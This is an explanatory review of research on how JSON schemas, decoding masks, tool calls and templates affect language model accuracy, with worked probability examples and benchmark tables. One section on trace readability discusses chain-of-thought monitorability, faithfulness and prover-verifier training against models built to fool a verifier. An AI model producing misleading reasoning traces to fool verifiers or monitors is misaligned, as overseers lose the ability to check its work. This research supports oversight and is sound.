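# What imposed structure on an AI agent's trace costs in capability, and whether the cost can be recovered

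## What a trace is, how structure is imposed on it, and how the cost is measured

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one, and the model reads that token along with everything before it. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with software tools. It can search files, run code or add an event to a calendar, and it reads each result before it writes the next step. An agent's trace is the text the model produces on the way to its result, including reasoning, messages to tools and intermediate statements.

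Developers usually impose some structure on a trace so that software can parse its fields and the people supervising the agent can follow its reasoning. Experimental results conflict on whether these requirements make a model worse at its task. The measured losses range from none to most of the model's correct answers.

### Why the written steps matter

A standard transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how many operations it can carry out one after another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, while a suitable transformer that first writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. Tracking a ball under shuffled cups is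 a serial problem, because each swap acts on the result of the previous one. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time.

Existing models do depend on their written reasoning. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) had open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters reason in writing about competition mathematics, then erased the reasoning before they answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. Nobody knows how well a single pass could do on these problems, so some of the drop may come from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. Still, a rule about what a model may write can change what it is able to work out. The theory does not require the written steps to be readable by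 people or to describe anything truthfully.

### One task written four ways

The request below resembles a calendar task that Ray (2026) gave small models in *The Constraint Tax*. On Thursday 3 December 2026, a user asks for half an hour with Leo next Tuesday, straight after a 2 pm call that lasts 45 minutes.

Free prose:

```
Next Tuesday is 8 December. The call starts at 14:00 and runs
45 minutes, so it ends at 14:45. I'll book Leo from 14:45 to 15:15.
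```

JSON, a common text format for data, with a reasoning field:

```
{"reasoning": "Next Tuesday is 8 December. The call ends at 14:45.",
 "date": "2026-12-08", "start": "14:45", "minutes": 30, "attendee": "Leo"}
```

A bare tool call, which names an outside function and supplies its arguments:

```
create_event(date="2026-12-08", start="14:45", minutes=30, attendee="Leo")
```

A fixed step-by-step template:

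```
1. Resolve the date: next Tuesday = 8 December
2. Resolve the time: 14:00 + 45 minutes = 14:45
3. Resolve the length: half an hour = 30 minutes
4. Build the event: 8 December, 14:45, 30 minutes, Leo
```

All four end with the same meeting. In three of them the model works out 14:45 before committing to a start time, but in the bare call it has to produce the time without any earlier working. Field order matters for the same reason. If the reasoning field came last in the JSON object, the model would commit to a time before writing its working. The template leaves room for working but also determines which questions the model considers, and this one has no line for checking whether Leo is free.

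### Five ways of imposing structure

The least restrictive way to impose structure is to describe the format in the prompt, often with a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields, types and order that an output must have. The model can still produce output that doesn't follow the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) asked six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and only 55.7% of the outputs were valid.

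At each step of constrained decoding, software masks every token that would break the schema. In the same experiments, this raised validity to 92.2%. Validity can fall short of 100% because, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains, a mask controls what the model can emit at each step but doesn't guarantee that the output will end or that its content is right.

With a tool interface, the developer describes functions and their arguments to the provider's system, and the model replies with a tool call. Some settings let the model write text before the call, and others force it to make the call immediately. A reasoning template prescribes the reasoning steps as well as the layout. Training changes the model so that it writes in a certain way without being asked. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) rewarded a model at OpenAI for correct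 solutions that a smaller model rated as convincing. The solutions became orderly even though the training enforced no layout.

These methods can also serve different purposes. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of constraint. Format constraints govern elements such as brackets and field names, validity constraints rule out impossible answers such as a word where a number belongs, and a third kind restricts the reasoning itself. A mask can enforce any of the three, so the term "constrained decoding" identifies the mechanism but not the kind of constraint.

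### What a mask does to the next token

Let h be everything the model has read and written so far, p(z | h) the probability it gives to token z, and A(h) the set of tokens that the schema allows next. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the masked probability as

$$q(z \mid h) = \frac{p(z \mid h)\,\mathbf{1}[z \in A(h)]}{\alpha(h)}, \qquad \alpha(h) = \sum_{a \in A(h)} p(a \mid h).$$

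The indicator **1** equals one for an allowed token and zero for any other. The divisor α, called the feasible mass, is the total probability the model had given to allowed tokens. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model is about to answer a word problem. It gives "Let" a probability of 0.7, the digit 4 a probability of 0.2 and the digit 7 a probability of 0.1. The schema allows only a digit, so the feasible mass is 0.3. The mask removes "Let" and rescales the probability of 4 to 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, and that of 7 to 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, which keeps their original ratio. The model must now pick a digit before doing any working, and it is more likely to pick 4. Without the mask, it might have written "Let x be the number of boxes" and worked out that the answer was 7.

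Masking one token at a time can also change which valid answer is most likely. Suppose the field must end after one digit. Without the mask, the model would have ended it with probability 0.9 after a 7, but only 0.1 after a 4, because it would probably have gone on to write 45. Since the first digit was 7 with probability 0.1 and 4 with probability 0.2, the complete outputs "7" and "4" had original probabilities of 0.09 and 0.02. Sampling complete valid outputs in those proportions would give 7 about 82% of the time. Token-by-token masking gives 7 only 33% of the time, because it chooses the first digit without accounting for how unlikely the model was to stop after a 4.

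Reddy and colleagues show what this can look like in practice. Asked for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81, with a mask that allowed only a one-field JSON object, a model answered 27. That is the value of 2x − 1, two steps short of the solution: the model still had to add 1 and halve the result. Given a free draft to read first, the model answered 14, which is correct. This is a single illustrative case, but the error is just what one would expect from a model that had to answer halfway through its working. (Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask cannot lower accuracy when prompt, reasoning and required format all stay the same; here the reasoning did not.)

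Because masks act on tokens, details that a person would hardly notice can also affect results. *Lost in Space* (2025) found that performance under masking changed with a leading space, the way a number was written, or a line break.

### Measuring the cost

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as a model's free-form performance minus its performance when a format is required, in percentage points, so a positive value is a loss. The free-form baseline is the same model on the same problems with no format requested or enforced. Ray's "constraint tax" is similar, but its baseline may itself be JSON requested in the prompt, and Ray counts any gain as zero. The two papers' figures are therefore not directly comparable.

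The comparison should use the same problems in both conditions, because problems vary so much in difficulty that two separate samples could differ by luck. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, once with free reasoning and once with JSON. The outcome was the same on 120 problems. The model solved ten only in free form and three only in JSON, a net loss of seven problems, or 5.3 points. McNemar's test, the usual one for such pairs, uses only the 13 problems where the outcomes differed. If the format made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favor either format, and a split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur about 9% of the time. The 5.3-point loss is therefore only suggestive evidence that JSON lowers accuracy.

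The two runs being compared should also take place at about the same time. When Fan repeated a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long schema, accuracy was 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the first batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers. That may be right, but results in the other conditions held steady, so it is hard to rule out an effect of the format.

Even in a well-paired experiment, an apparent loss of ability can have another source, most simply the program that extracts the answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Lee and colleagues first used fixed rules to find and compare answers, and the rules marked "10%" wrong where the key had "10". They missed correct answers more often in structured outputs than in free ones. Replacing the rules with a language model as judge cut the average tax from 10.1 points to 6.6. The bias can also run the other way.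 Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that free answers vary so much in form that developers often use JSON just to make them easier to parse.

Truncation can do far more damage. Every run has a limit on output length, and a wordy schema uses up more of it. Fan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on hard mathematics problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Accuracy was 88.7% in free form and 52.5% in JSON, but 49% of the JSON answers had hit the limit. At 8,192 tokens only 2% did, and accuracy rose to 84.0%. A tax of 36.2 points had shrunk to 4.7. (The same remedy did almost nothing for OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, whose answers had all fitted in the first place.)

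*The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports a similar gap on school word problems. Under a 512-token limit, finished answers were right 99.0% of the time and truncated ones 31.8%, though some of that gap arises because harder problems need longer answers. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it uses the same benchmarks throughout. Cutting one model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. Versions trained to be brief kept 61.0% and 62.3% at about the same output length, so short reasoning was evidently good enough when the model could finish it.

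Format instructions are also longer than a plain request, and the extra text may distract the model. Fan's free-form prompt had 82 characters and the JSON prompt had 1,774. As a control, Fan wrote a 1,280-character prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7% with it, so eight of the 36.2 points lost came from the longer instructions. The other 28.2 points still include losses from truncated answers, so this control alone does not isolate the effect of JSON.

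Forcing a tool call creates a different problem because it can remove the reasoning as well as the free format. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% on Fan's problems in free form and 10% when it had to call a function. Its typical output shrank from 752 tokens to 328, nearly all of them function arguments. The 50-point drop is a real loss from using that interface, but it is weak evidence of how much writing valid JSON hurts performance.

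Schema validity should be reported separately from accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the mask made many more outputs valid, but accuracy was 55.7% with it, 57.3% without it and 61.5% in free form. A valid object can also be wrong in ways no parser will catch. One of Ray's models, for example, booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes.

### What a reader can inspect

People impose structure on a trace partly to check what a model did, so the trace's readability matters as well as the model's accuracy. "Readable" covers at least five different properties, and a change that restores accuracy may preserve one and lose another.

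| Property | Question | How the booking trace could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parseable | Can software read it and match it to the schema? | A bracket is missing |
| Legible | Can a person or a weaker model follow it and spot errors? | The working is in private shorthand |
| Checkable | Does a given verifier accept right solutions and resist wrong ones? | A fluent argument for 15:00 gets through |
| Monitorable | Can an observer predict some property of the agent's behaviour from it? | Nothing suggests that the agent will also invite Leo's manager |
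| Faithful | Does it reflect what produced the answer? | The trace adds up the times, but the model had copied 14:45 from an old booking |

A legible trace is not necessarily correct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4, and confused reasoning can get a 4 if a person can follow the confusion. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether all the necessary steps are present. A complete derivation in a language the user cannot read would get 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility.

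Checkability is stricter because it assumes that a model may try to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues require completeness (the model's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them) and soundness (the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from a model trained to fool it). In practice they approximate both. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained this way instead of for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, drop correctness from the definition of checkability because a model can fail some problems and still give checkable proofs on others. They also have their own definition of "faithful", under which a rewritten solution only needs the same final answer as the original and could reach it by an entirely different route.

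*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts Guan and colleagues' definition of monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", so it depends on both the monitor and the property. Evidence that a trace is faithful does not establish that it is monitorable, or vice versa. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a model that looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal linked to one of the model's stated reasoning steps changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals, which is modest evidence that the step contributed to the answer. Yet a jury of three OpenAI models, given the trace and the reference answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time,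 below the 53% it would have scored by always choosing the most common grade.

Many current models write separate reasoning, known as thinking, before the visible answer. Providers may hide this reasoning or release only a summary, so a reader may not see the original trace. A summary can omit hesitations and reversals that would have indicated how confident the model was, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

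## The 2024 JSON experiment and the dispute over it

Much of the disagreement about how format rules affect capability goes back to the August 2024 preprint *Let Me Speak Freely?*. Tam and colleagues, at the AI company Appier and National Taiwan University, gave five models the same questions under increasingly strict format rules. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Developers have long since replaced all five, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

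### Conditions and results

Three of the tasks require several steps of reasoning. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of several names, and in Shuffled Objects, it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. The other four are classification tasks: choosing among 49 diagnoses for a patient (DDXPlus), sorting financial texts by topic, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and labelling stereotypes.

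In the loosest condition, the model answered in free text. In the next, it answered freely and then converted its own answer to the required format, which reduced performance very little on most models. The third condition described a JSON, XML or YAML schema in the prompt. The strictest used JSON mode, a provider setting meant to ensure valid JSON. The schemas had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Tam and colleagues averaged results over nine wordings of each prompt and used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers from the responses.

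For the three models with JSON-mode results, the average scores in percent on two reasoning tasks and the diagnosis task were:

| Task | Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
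| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| DDXPlus | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions hurt reasoning, and that stricter ones generally hurt more. GPT-3.5's scores on school mathematics and Last Letter fit this conclusion well, but several other models' scores don't. Llama did better at school mathematics in JSON mode than when the prompt only asked for JSON. Asking Gemini for JSON didn't lower its school mathematics score, and it raised its Last Letter score by almost 12 points. On diagnosis, JSON helped every model, and JSON mode doubled Gemini's score. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format narrows the range of possible answers, so the model makes fewer mistakes in choosing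 one.

The scores also varied widely. GPT-3.5 averaged 25.2% on Last Letter with a standard deviation of 29 points across the nine prompts, so the wording of the prompt evidently mattered about as much as the format. When the prompt asked for YAML instead, it scored 66.9%, ten points above its free-text score.

Some of the losses came from invalid JSON. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt gave a JSON schema, but 60% of those responses did not parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying any fields, Haiku scored 87.0%. Invalid output cannot explain all of the losses, because GPT-3.5 lost 27 points on the same problems even though 99.9% of its JSON responses parsed.

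### The order of the fields

The near-zero scores on Last Letter have a simpler explanation. When Tam and colleagues looked at GPT-3.5's JSON-mode responses, every one of them had the answer before the reasoning. Suppose the question asks for the last letters of "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca". Two correct responses could look like this:

```
{"reasoning": "Camilo ends in o, Becky in y, Eliza in a, Rebecca in a.",
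 "answer": "oyaa"}

{"answer": "oyaa",
 "reasoning": "Camilo ends in o, Becky in y, Eliza in a, Rebecca in a."}
```

Most software treats these as the same object because it looks up fields by name. But a model writes from left to right, so in the second object it has to write "oyaa" before any reasoning, as in the bare calendar call. The reasoning that follows can only justify that answer.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, isolated this effect by having GPT-4o answer reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark using the same two fields, three times in each order. It got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first.

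Developers can put the answer before the reasoning without meaning to. When Castillo reran the 2024 tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), Google's Python software sorted the fields alphabetically before passing them to the model, which put "answer" ahead of "reasoning". Renaming the answer field "solution" restored the intended order. With that change and better prompts, Gemini scored 93.0% on GSM8K and 81.3% on Last Letter under an enforced schema, while Tam and colleagues had reported 47.8% and 0.7%. Google's newer software appears to have fixed the sorting, but the problem is not limited to one provider. In *Let Me Structure Freely?* (2025), a PyData Global conference talk, Khan Academy traced unreliable output in its AI tutor to the way Python programs order fields.

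A later version of *Let Me Speak Freely?* added tests of GPT-4o-mini with a newer OpenAI setting that enforces a full schema. On GSM8K, the model scored 94.6% in free text, 91.7% with the enforced schema and 87.2% when the prompt only requested JSON. The model scored higher with the enforced schema than with the prompt alone on all three reasoning tasks, and higher than in free text on Last Letter. These results are evidence against a general rule that stricter formats reduce accuracy more.

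### The reply from .txt

On 20 November 2024 the company .txt published a rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. The company sells software for structured generation, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B and reported that structure helped on all of them: 78% with structure against 77% without on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects.

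Kurt explained the Last Letter test in most detail. One of the original JSON-mode prompts for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Kurt's replacement described both fields, put the reasoning first and included a worked example with four names, like the test questions. An example in the original free-text prompts had only two. Kurt's prompt also used the chat format Llama was trained on. A mask then limited the reasoning to 250 characters and the answer to four capital letters.

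Kurt also replaced the parser. The free-text answers that the original team recorded for one prompt scored 35% when parsed with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku, and 61% with looser patterns that Kurt wrote by hand.

The objection about prompts is valid, but only for JSON mode. There, the model never saw the required fields, an obvious disadvantage, so Llama's 7.6% on Last Letter is weak evidence of how much JSON lowers accuracy when the prompt explains it. In the condition where the prompt requested JSON, it also described the fields, in wording close to that of the free-text version, and Llama still lost 42 points on Last Letter with almost no parsing errors.

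Kurt is also right that JSON mode is not the same as constrained decoding with a schema. A schema that required reasoning first, enforced through constrained decoding, would have prevented GPT-3.5 from giving its answer before its reasoning.

The objection about the parser is weaker. If Claude missed correct answers in the free text, a better parser would raise the free-form baseline and make the format tax larger. Kurt's comparison does show that scores depend heavily on the parser, since the same recorded answers scored anywhere from 35% to 61%. This also matters for .txt's own earlier benchmark. *Structured Generation Improves LLM performance* compared parsed free text with enforced output on eight models and 1,319 school problems, so any correct free-text answer the parser missed would look like a benefit of enforcement.

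Kurt's claim that structure improves performance goes beyond the results. The 73% baseline on Last Letter came from the new JSON prompt with the mask switched off, not from free text, so the four-point gain estimates the mask's effect once the model has been asked for JSON. On 150 questions, four points is about six answers, a difference that could easily be chance unless the mask almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

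Kurt got 66% on free text with a worked example in the prompt. The original authors replied on the discussion page for *Let Me Speak Freely?* that the example had lowered the score. In their own runs, the same prompt scored 57.3% with an example and 78.0% without one. The best free-text result is therefore one point above Kurt's best JSON result. For this model and task, a good JSON prompt with a mask did about as well as a good free-text prompt, which supports neither side's main claim.

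### A causal study with mostly null results

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at American Express tried to settle the dispute with a more careful design in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, which appeared in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. They had GPT-4o answer eight sets of questions in free text, JSON, XML and YAML. They requested the format in the prompt but did not enforce it, and they always put the reasoning field first. They also varied the instruction by asking the model to work as a teacher, a chef or a detective, for example.

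They then sorted the results into five possible causal structures:

| Structure | What affects whether the answer is right |
|---|---|
| Independence | Neither format nor instruction |
| Single cause from output format | Format only |
| Single cause from instruction | Instruction only |
| Collider without m-bias | Both |
| Collider with m-bias | Both, and the two are also correlated among answers that are equally right or wrong |

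A collider is a variable with two causes. Looking only at cases with the same outcome can make unrelated causes appear linked, which is called m-bias. For example, if an answer is wrong despite a good instruction, the format is more likely to be the cause. To choose among the structures, Yuan and colleagues tested separately whether changing the format and changing the instruction affected accuracy, and looked for m-bias only where both did.

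They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of dataset and format, each counted twice, at significance thresholds of 5% and 10%. Format had a significant effect in two of the 24 combinations at 5% and three at 10%. Even if format never mattered, 24 tests would produce about one false positive at 5% and two or three at 10%. The significant effects also went in both directions. JSON lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%.

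These results rule out a large loss for GPT-4o on several of the tasks. With JSON it scored 95.1% on GSM8K, against 95.4% in free text, and 95.6% on Last Letter, against 94.0%. None of the results resembles the sharp drops of 2024. Fan cites the study as a reason to think confounding may explain the earlier effects.

A statistically insignificant result does not rule out an effect. One dataset, on running computer networks, had only 40 questions, and GPT-4o's rise in accuracy from 25% to 33% with JSON was not statistically significant. The sample question has four options, so guessing would also score about 25%, and a format could hardly push accuracy below that. On GSM8K and Last Letter, the questions may be easy enough for GPT-4o that a format could make reasoning harder without causing many wrong answers. The schema also had just two fields, in a favorable order, so the study provides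 little evidence about longer schemas or ones that put the answer first.

Results for other models vary more. Yuan and colleagues tested the general-purpose model GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 on three of the datasets. On Shuffled Objects, GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% to 85.9% with JSON and to 93.4% with YAML, a larger loss than the older GPT-4o had shown. o3 scored 98.8% in free text and 100% in all three formats. Neither model showed a significant effect on the other two datasets. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning models are more resilient. That is plausible, since o3 thinks before it begins the formatted answer, but perfect scores on one easy task and null results on two others are weak evidence.

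In an appendix on small models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.6% on GSM8K in free text, 83.3% when the prompt asked for XML, and 58.6% when it asked for JSON. Excluding invalid responses barely changed the 25-point drop from free text to JSON. Llama 3 8B had lost a similar 26 points on the same task in 2024, but neither field order nor a mask can be responsible for the drop here.

### Request, mask or measurement

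Nobody in this exchange varied the format request and the decoding mask separately while holding everything else constant. In the 2024 JSON-mode tests, the prompt, the field order and the decoding could all change at once. Kurt's clearest comparison changed only the mask. Yuan and colleagues mostly changed only the request, though they also tried function calling with GPT-4o and again found little effect.

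There is some evidence for each explanation. Llama 3.1's loss on GSM8K suggests that the request for JSON lowers accuracy. Castillo's rerun on Gemini suggests that the mask does, or at least the provider's way of applying a schema. Even with the fields in the right order, accuracy on Shuffled Objects was 97.2% in free text, 92.3% with JSON requested and 86.2% with the schema enforced. Measurement could matter just as much. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's free-text answers on GSM8K scored 75.5% when a language model extracted them and 43.7% when a fixed pattern did. The model scored 49.3% with JSON, so JSON would look 26 points worse than free text by the first method and slightly better by the second.

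*ToolScan* (2024), a benchmark of errors in tool use, noted that the original experiment had not identified a cause. It offered another hypothesis, that extra spaces, colons and indentation leave a smaller share of the output for the task itself. No one directly compared the request with and without the mask until 2026, when Lee and colleagues did so and attributed most of the loss in open-weight models to the request.

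## Asking for a format versus enforcing it

Lee and colleagues made their comparison in April 2026 on six open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and 8B, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 32B and OLMo 3 7B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. They also tested four closed-weight models, which run only on their developers' servers: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

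### One prompt, with and without a mask

The models solved problems from MATH-500, four-option graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines who owns what (ZebraLogic). They answered in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with thinking switched off. The formats had room for reasoning as well as the answer. In the main comparison, the prompt contained the schema and two worked examples, and only the mask changed.

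For the open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and turning on the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues ran McNemar's test on each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a significant effect in 39. The request alone had a significant effect in 36 of those. The mask had a significant effect in 15, including three where the request did not.

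The mask's share of the loss is uneven and small on average, but probably real, since 72 tests at the 5% level would produce only about four false positives. On MATH-500 with JSON, requesting the format lowered the six models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3. SmolLM3 lost 11.9 points without the mask and 22.8 with it.

The capability lost by asking for a format is hard to separate completely from the capability lost by enforcing it. Without a mask, nearly half the outputs did not fit the schema, so a model could avoid some of the loss by ignoring the request. The mask changes the token probabilities and also forces such a model to comply, and the 1.6 points include both effects. Lee and colleagues left out the opposite condition, a mask with no mention of the format in the prompt, because it produces incoherent text.

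Better instructions did not solve the problem. Adding worked examples or a description of the schema left most of the loss in place.

### Shorter answers, and cases where structure helped

Format requests usually made answers shorter. Across about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, the structured one was shorter 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct free-form answers were least likely to become wrong when the structured version was about the same length. When it was much shorter or longer, more than 40% of them became wrong. The pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask.

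This fits the idea that a model asked for JSON makes more mistakes because it writes less of its working, but it is only a correlation. Questions on which answer length varies a lot may just be harder, and shortening cannot explain the errors in answers that got longer. Each model also answered only once per condition, with random sampling, so a second free-form attempt would have turned some right answers wrong too. The overall rates, 24.1% with the request alone and 25.9% with both the request and the mask, therefore overstate the damage from formatting, but the small gap between them is further evidence that the mask adds little.

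A request for LaTeX also lowered Qwen3 8B's quality score on WritingBench, a set of open-ended writing tasks, from 51.5% to 37.8%. The judge was another language model, and the markup itself might have lowered its scores, so Lee and colleagues removed the markup and had the plain text judged again, but the loss was still 10.1 points.

On the reasoning tasks, structure significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of 144 comparisons and raised it in four, counting masked and unmasked runs separately. Several of the gains came from poor free-form answers. SmolLM3 scored 22.9% on GPQA in free form, below the 25% expected from guessing, so a rule that made it choose a valid option could help without improving its reasoning. OLMo 3.1 32B gave up and guessed on 16% of the logic puzzles, but did so less often when it had a reasoning field to fill. Excluding those guesses removed three of its four gains.

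Other gains seem to come from better reasoning. In free form, Nemotron tended to fill in a table before working through a logic puzzle's clues, and early mistakes then spread. JSON's reasoning field led it to work clue by clue. Structure also raised GPT-5.4 nano's and Grok's scores on these puzzles. In a manual check of 100 improved answers from each model, most of the free-form failures were reasoning errors.

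### Closed models with little or no loss

Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average when the prompt requested a format. The table gives the average change in points from free form over the three reasoning tasks. The request column covers all four formats.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Format requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
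| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

These results show that a format tax is not inevitable, but they don't show how the developers avoided it. The developers may have trained the models on structured output, or better training in general may have reduced the tax. The schemas were also simple. Fan's longer schema lowered Haiku 4.5's score on hard mathematics by about five points, even after a higher length limit had removed most of the truncation.

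GPT-5.4 nano still lost accuracy under some masks. It scored 88.9% on MATH-500 in free form. Asking for XML in the prompt lowered that score by 2.7 points, while enforcing XML with a mask lowered it by 59.4 points, to 29.5%. Enforcing LaTeX lowered it by 28.7 points, but enforcing JSON raised it by 2.2. Under the XML and LaTeX masks, the model's outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and some contained placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been.

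Lee and colleagues think the likely reason is that OpenAI trained the model to work under JSON masks and the skill did not carry over to other formats. Their XML grammar also barred the characters < and > from the reasoning, so a model could not write an inequality in the usual way, but this restriction cannot be the main cause because the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. The average mask effect of 1.6 points on open models is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a particular model and format.

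### A measurement with the opposite result

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on evaluating and running open models, reports that asking for a format barely lowers accuracy and that most of the loss comes from enforcing the format with a mask. The test ran three models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with five random seeds and thinking disabled. Scores are in percent.

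| Condition | Qwen3 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free form | 90.9 | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| JSON requested | 95.1 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| JSON enforced | 93.9 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| Cost of request | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Cost of mask | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

Qwen3 and gpt-oss both had a negative overall cost, meaning they did better with enforced JSON than in free form. Verma also describes the gpt-oss result under the mask as noisy. The evidence against the mask therefore comes mainly from Llama.

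The tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A model that solves more than 90% of school problems can probably write less working and still get them right, while the same shortening could be costly on the harder problems that Lee and colleagues used. As in the earlier dispute, the free-form baseline may also depend on the scoring program: Verma reports elsewhere in the book that three rules for finding the answer in one fixed set of Qwen3 8B outputs gave scores from 54.6% to 90.4%. (The first run of the format test had its own problem. Qwen3 scored 27.2% in free form because thinking was still on and the answers hit the length limit.)

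An older result may explain what happened to Llama. Yuan and colleagues saw the same model fall from 83.6% to 58.6% on GSM8K when they only requested JSON in the prompt. Verma's figures are almost the same, 83.9% and 55.2%, but there the loss appears only with the mask. Perhaps this model scores somewhat under 60% whenever it reasons inside JSON. A firm prompt might be enough to make it do so, while after a looser one it might write its working first and add the JSON at the end, unless a mask prevents that. This is a guess, because the chapter does not print the prompt or the schema. If the schema had no reasoning field, or put the answer first, the mask would have removed the working altogether, and the drop under the mask would reflect the missing reasoning more than the effect of JSON.

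### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues proved in October 2026 that under certain conditions a mask can only help. Hold the prompt x and the reasoning r fixed, and let y be the correct answer, written as the tokens y₁ to y_T. Assume that y fits the schema. At each step the mask divides the probability of the next correct token by the feasible mass α. Multiplying the steps together gives

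$$q(y \mid x, r) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})}{\alpha_t} = \frac{p(y \mid x, r)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_T} \ge p(y \mid x, r).$$

Here p is the probability without the mask and q the probability with it. Each α is a sum of some of the model's probabilities, so it is at most one, and dividing by it cannot make the result smaller.

Suppose a model has finished its reasoning and the prompt asks for a bare JSON object. The model opens with a brace 80% of the time and with a Markdown code block the other 20%. When it opens with a brace, its answer is right 90% of the time. Without a mask, it therefore produces a correct bare object 72% of the time. A mask that rules out the code block raises this to 90%. If the model would always have followed the format anyway, the mask changes nothing.

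The result also holds for a model that always picks the most probable token. If each token of the correct answer was already the most probable one, removing other tokens doesn't change that.

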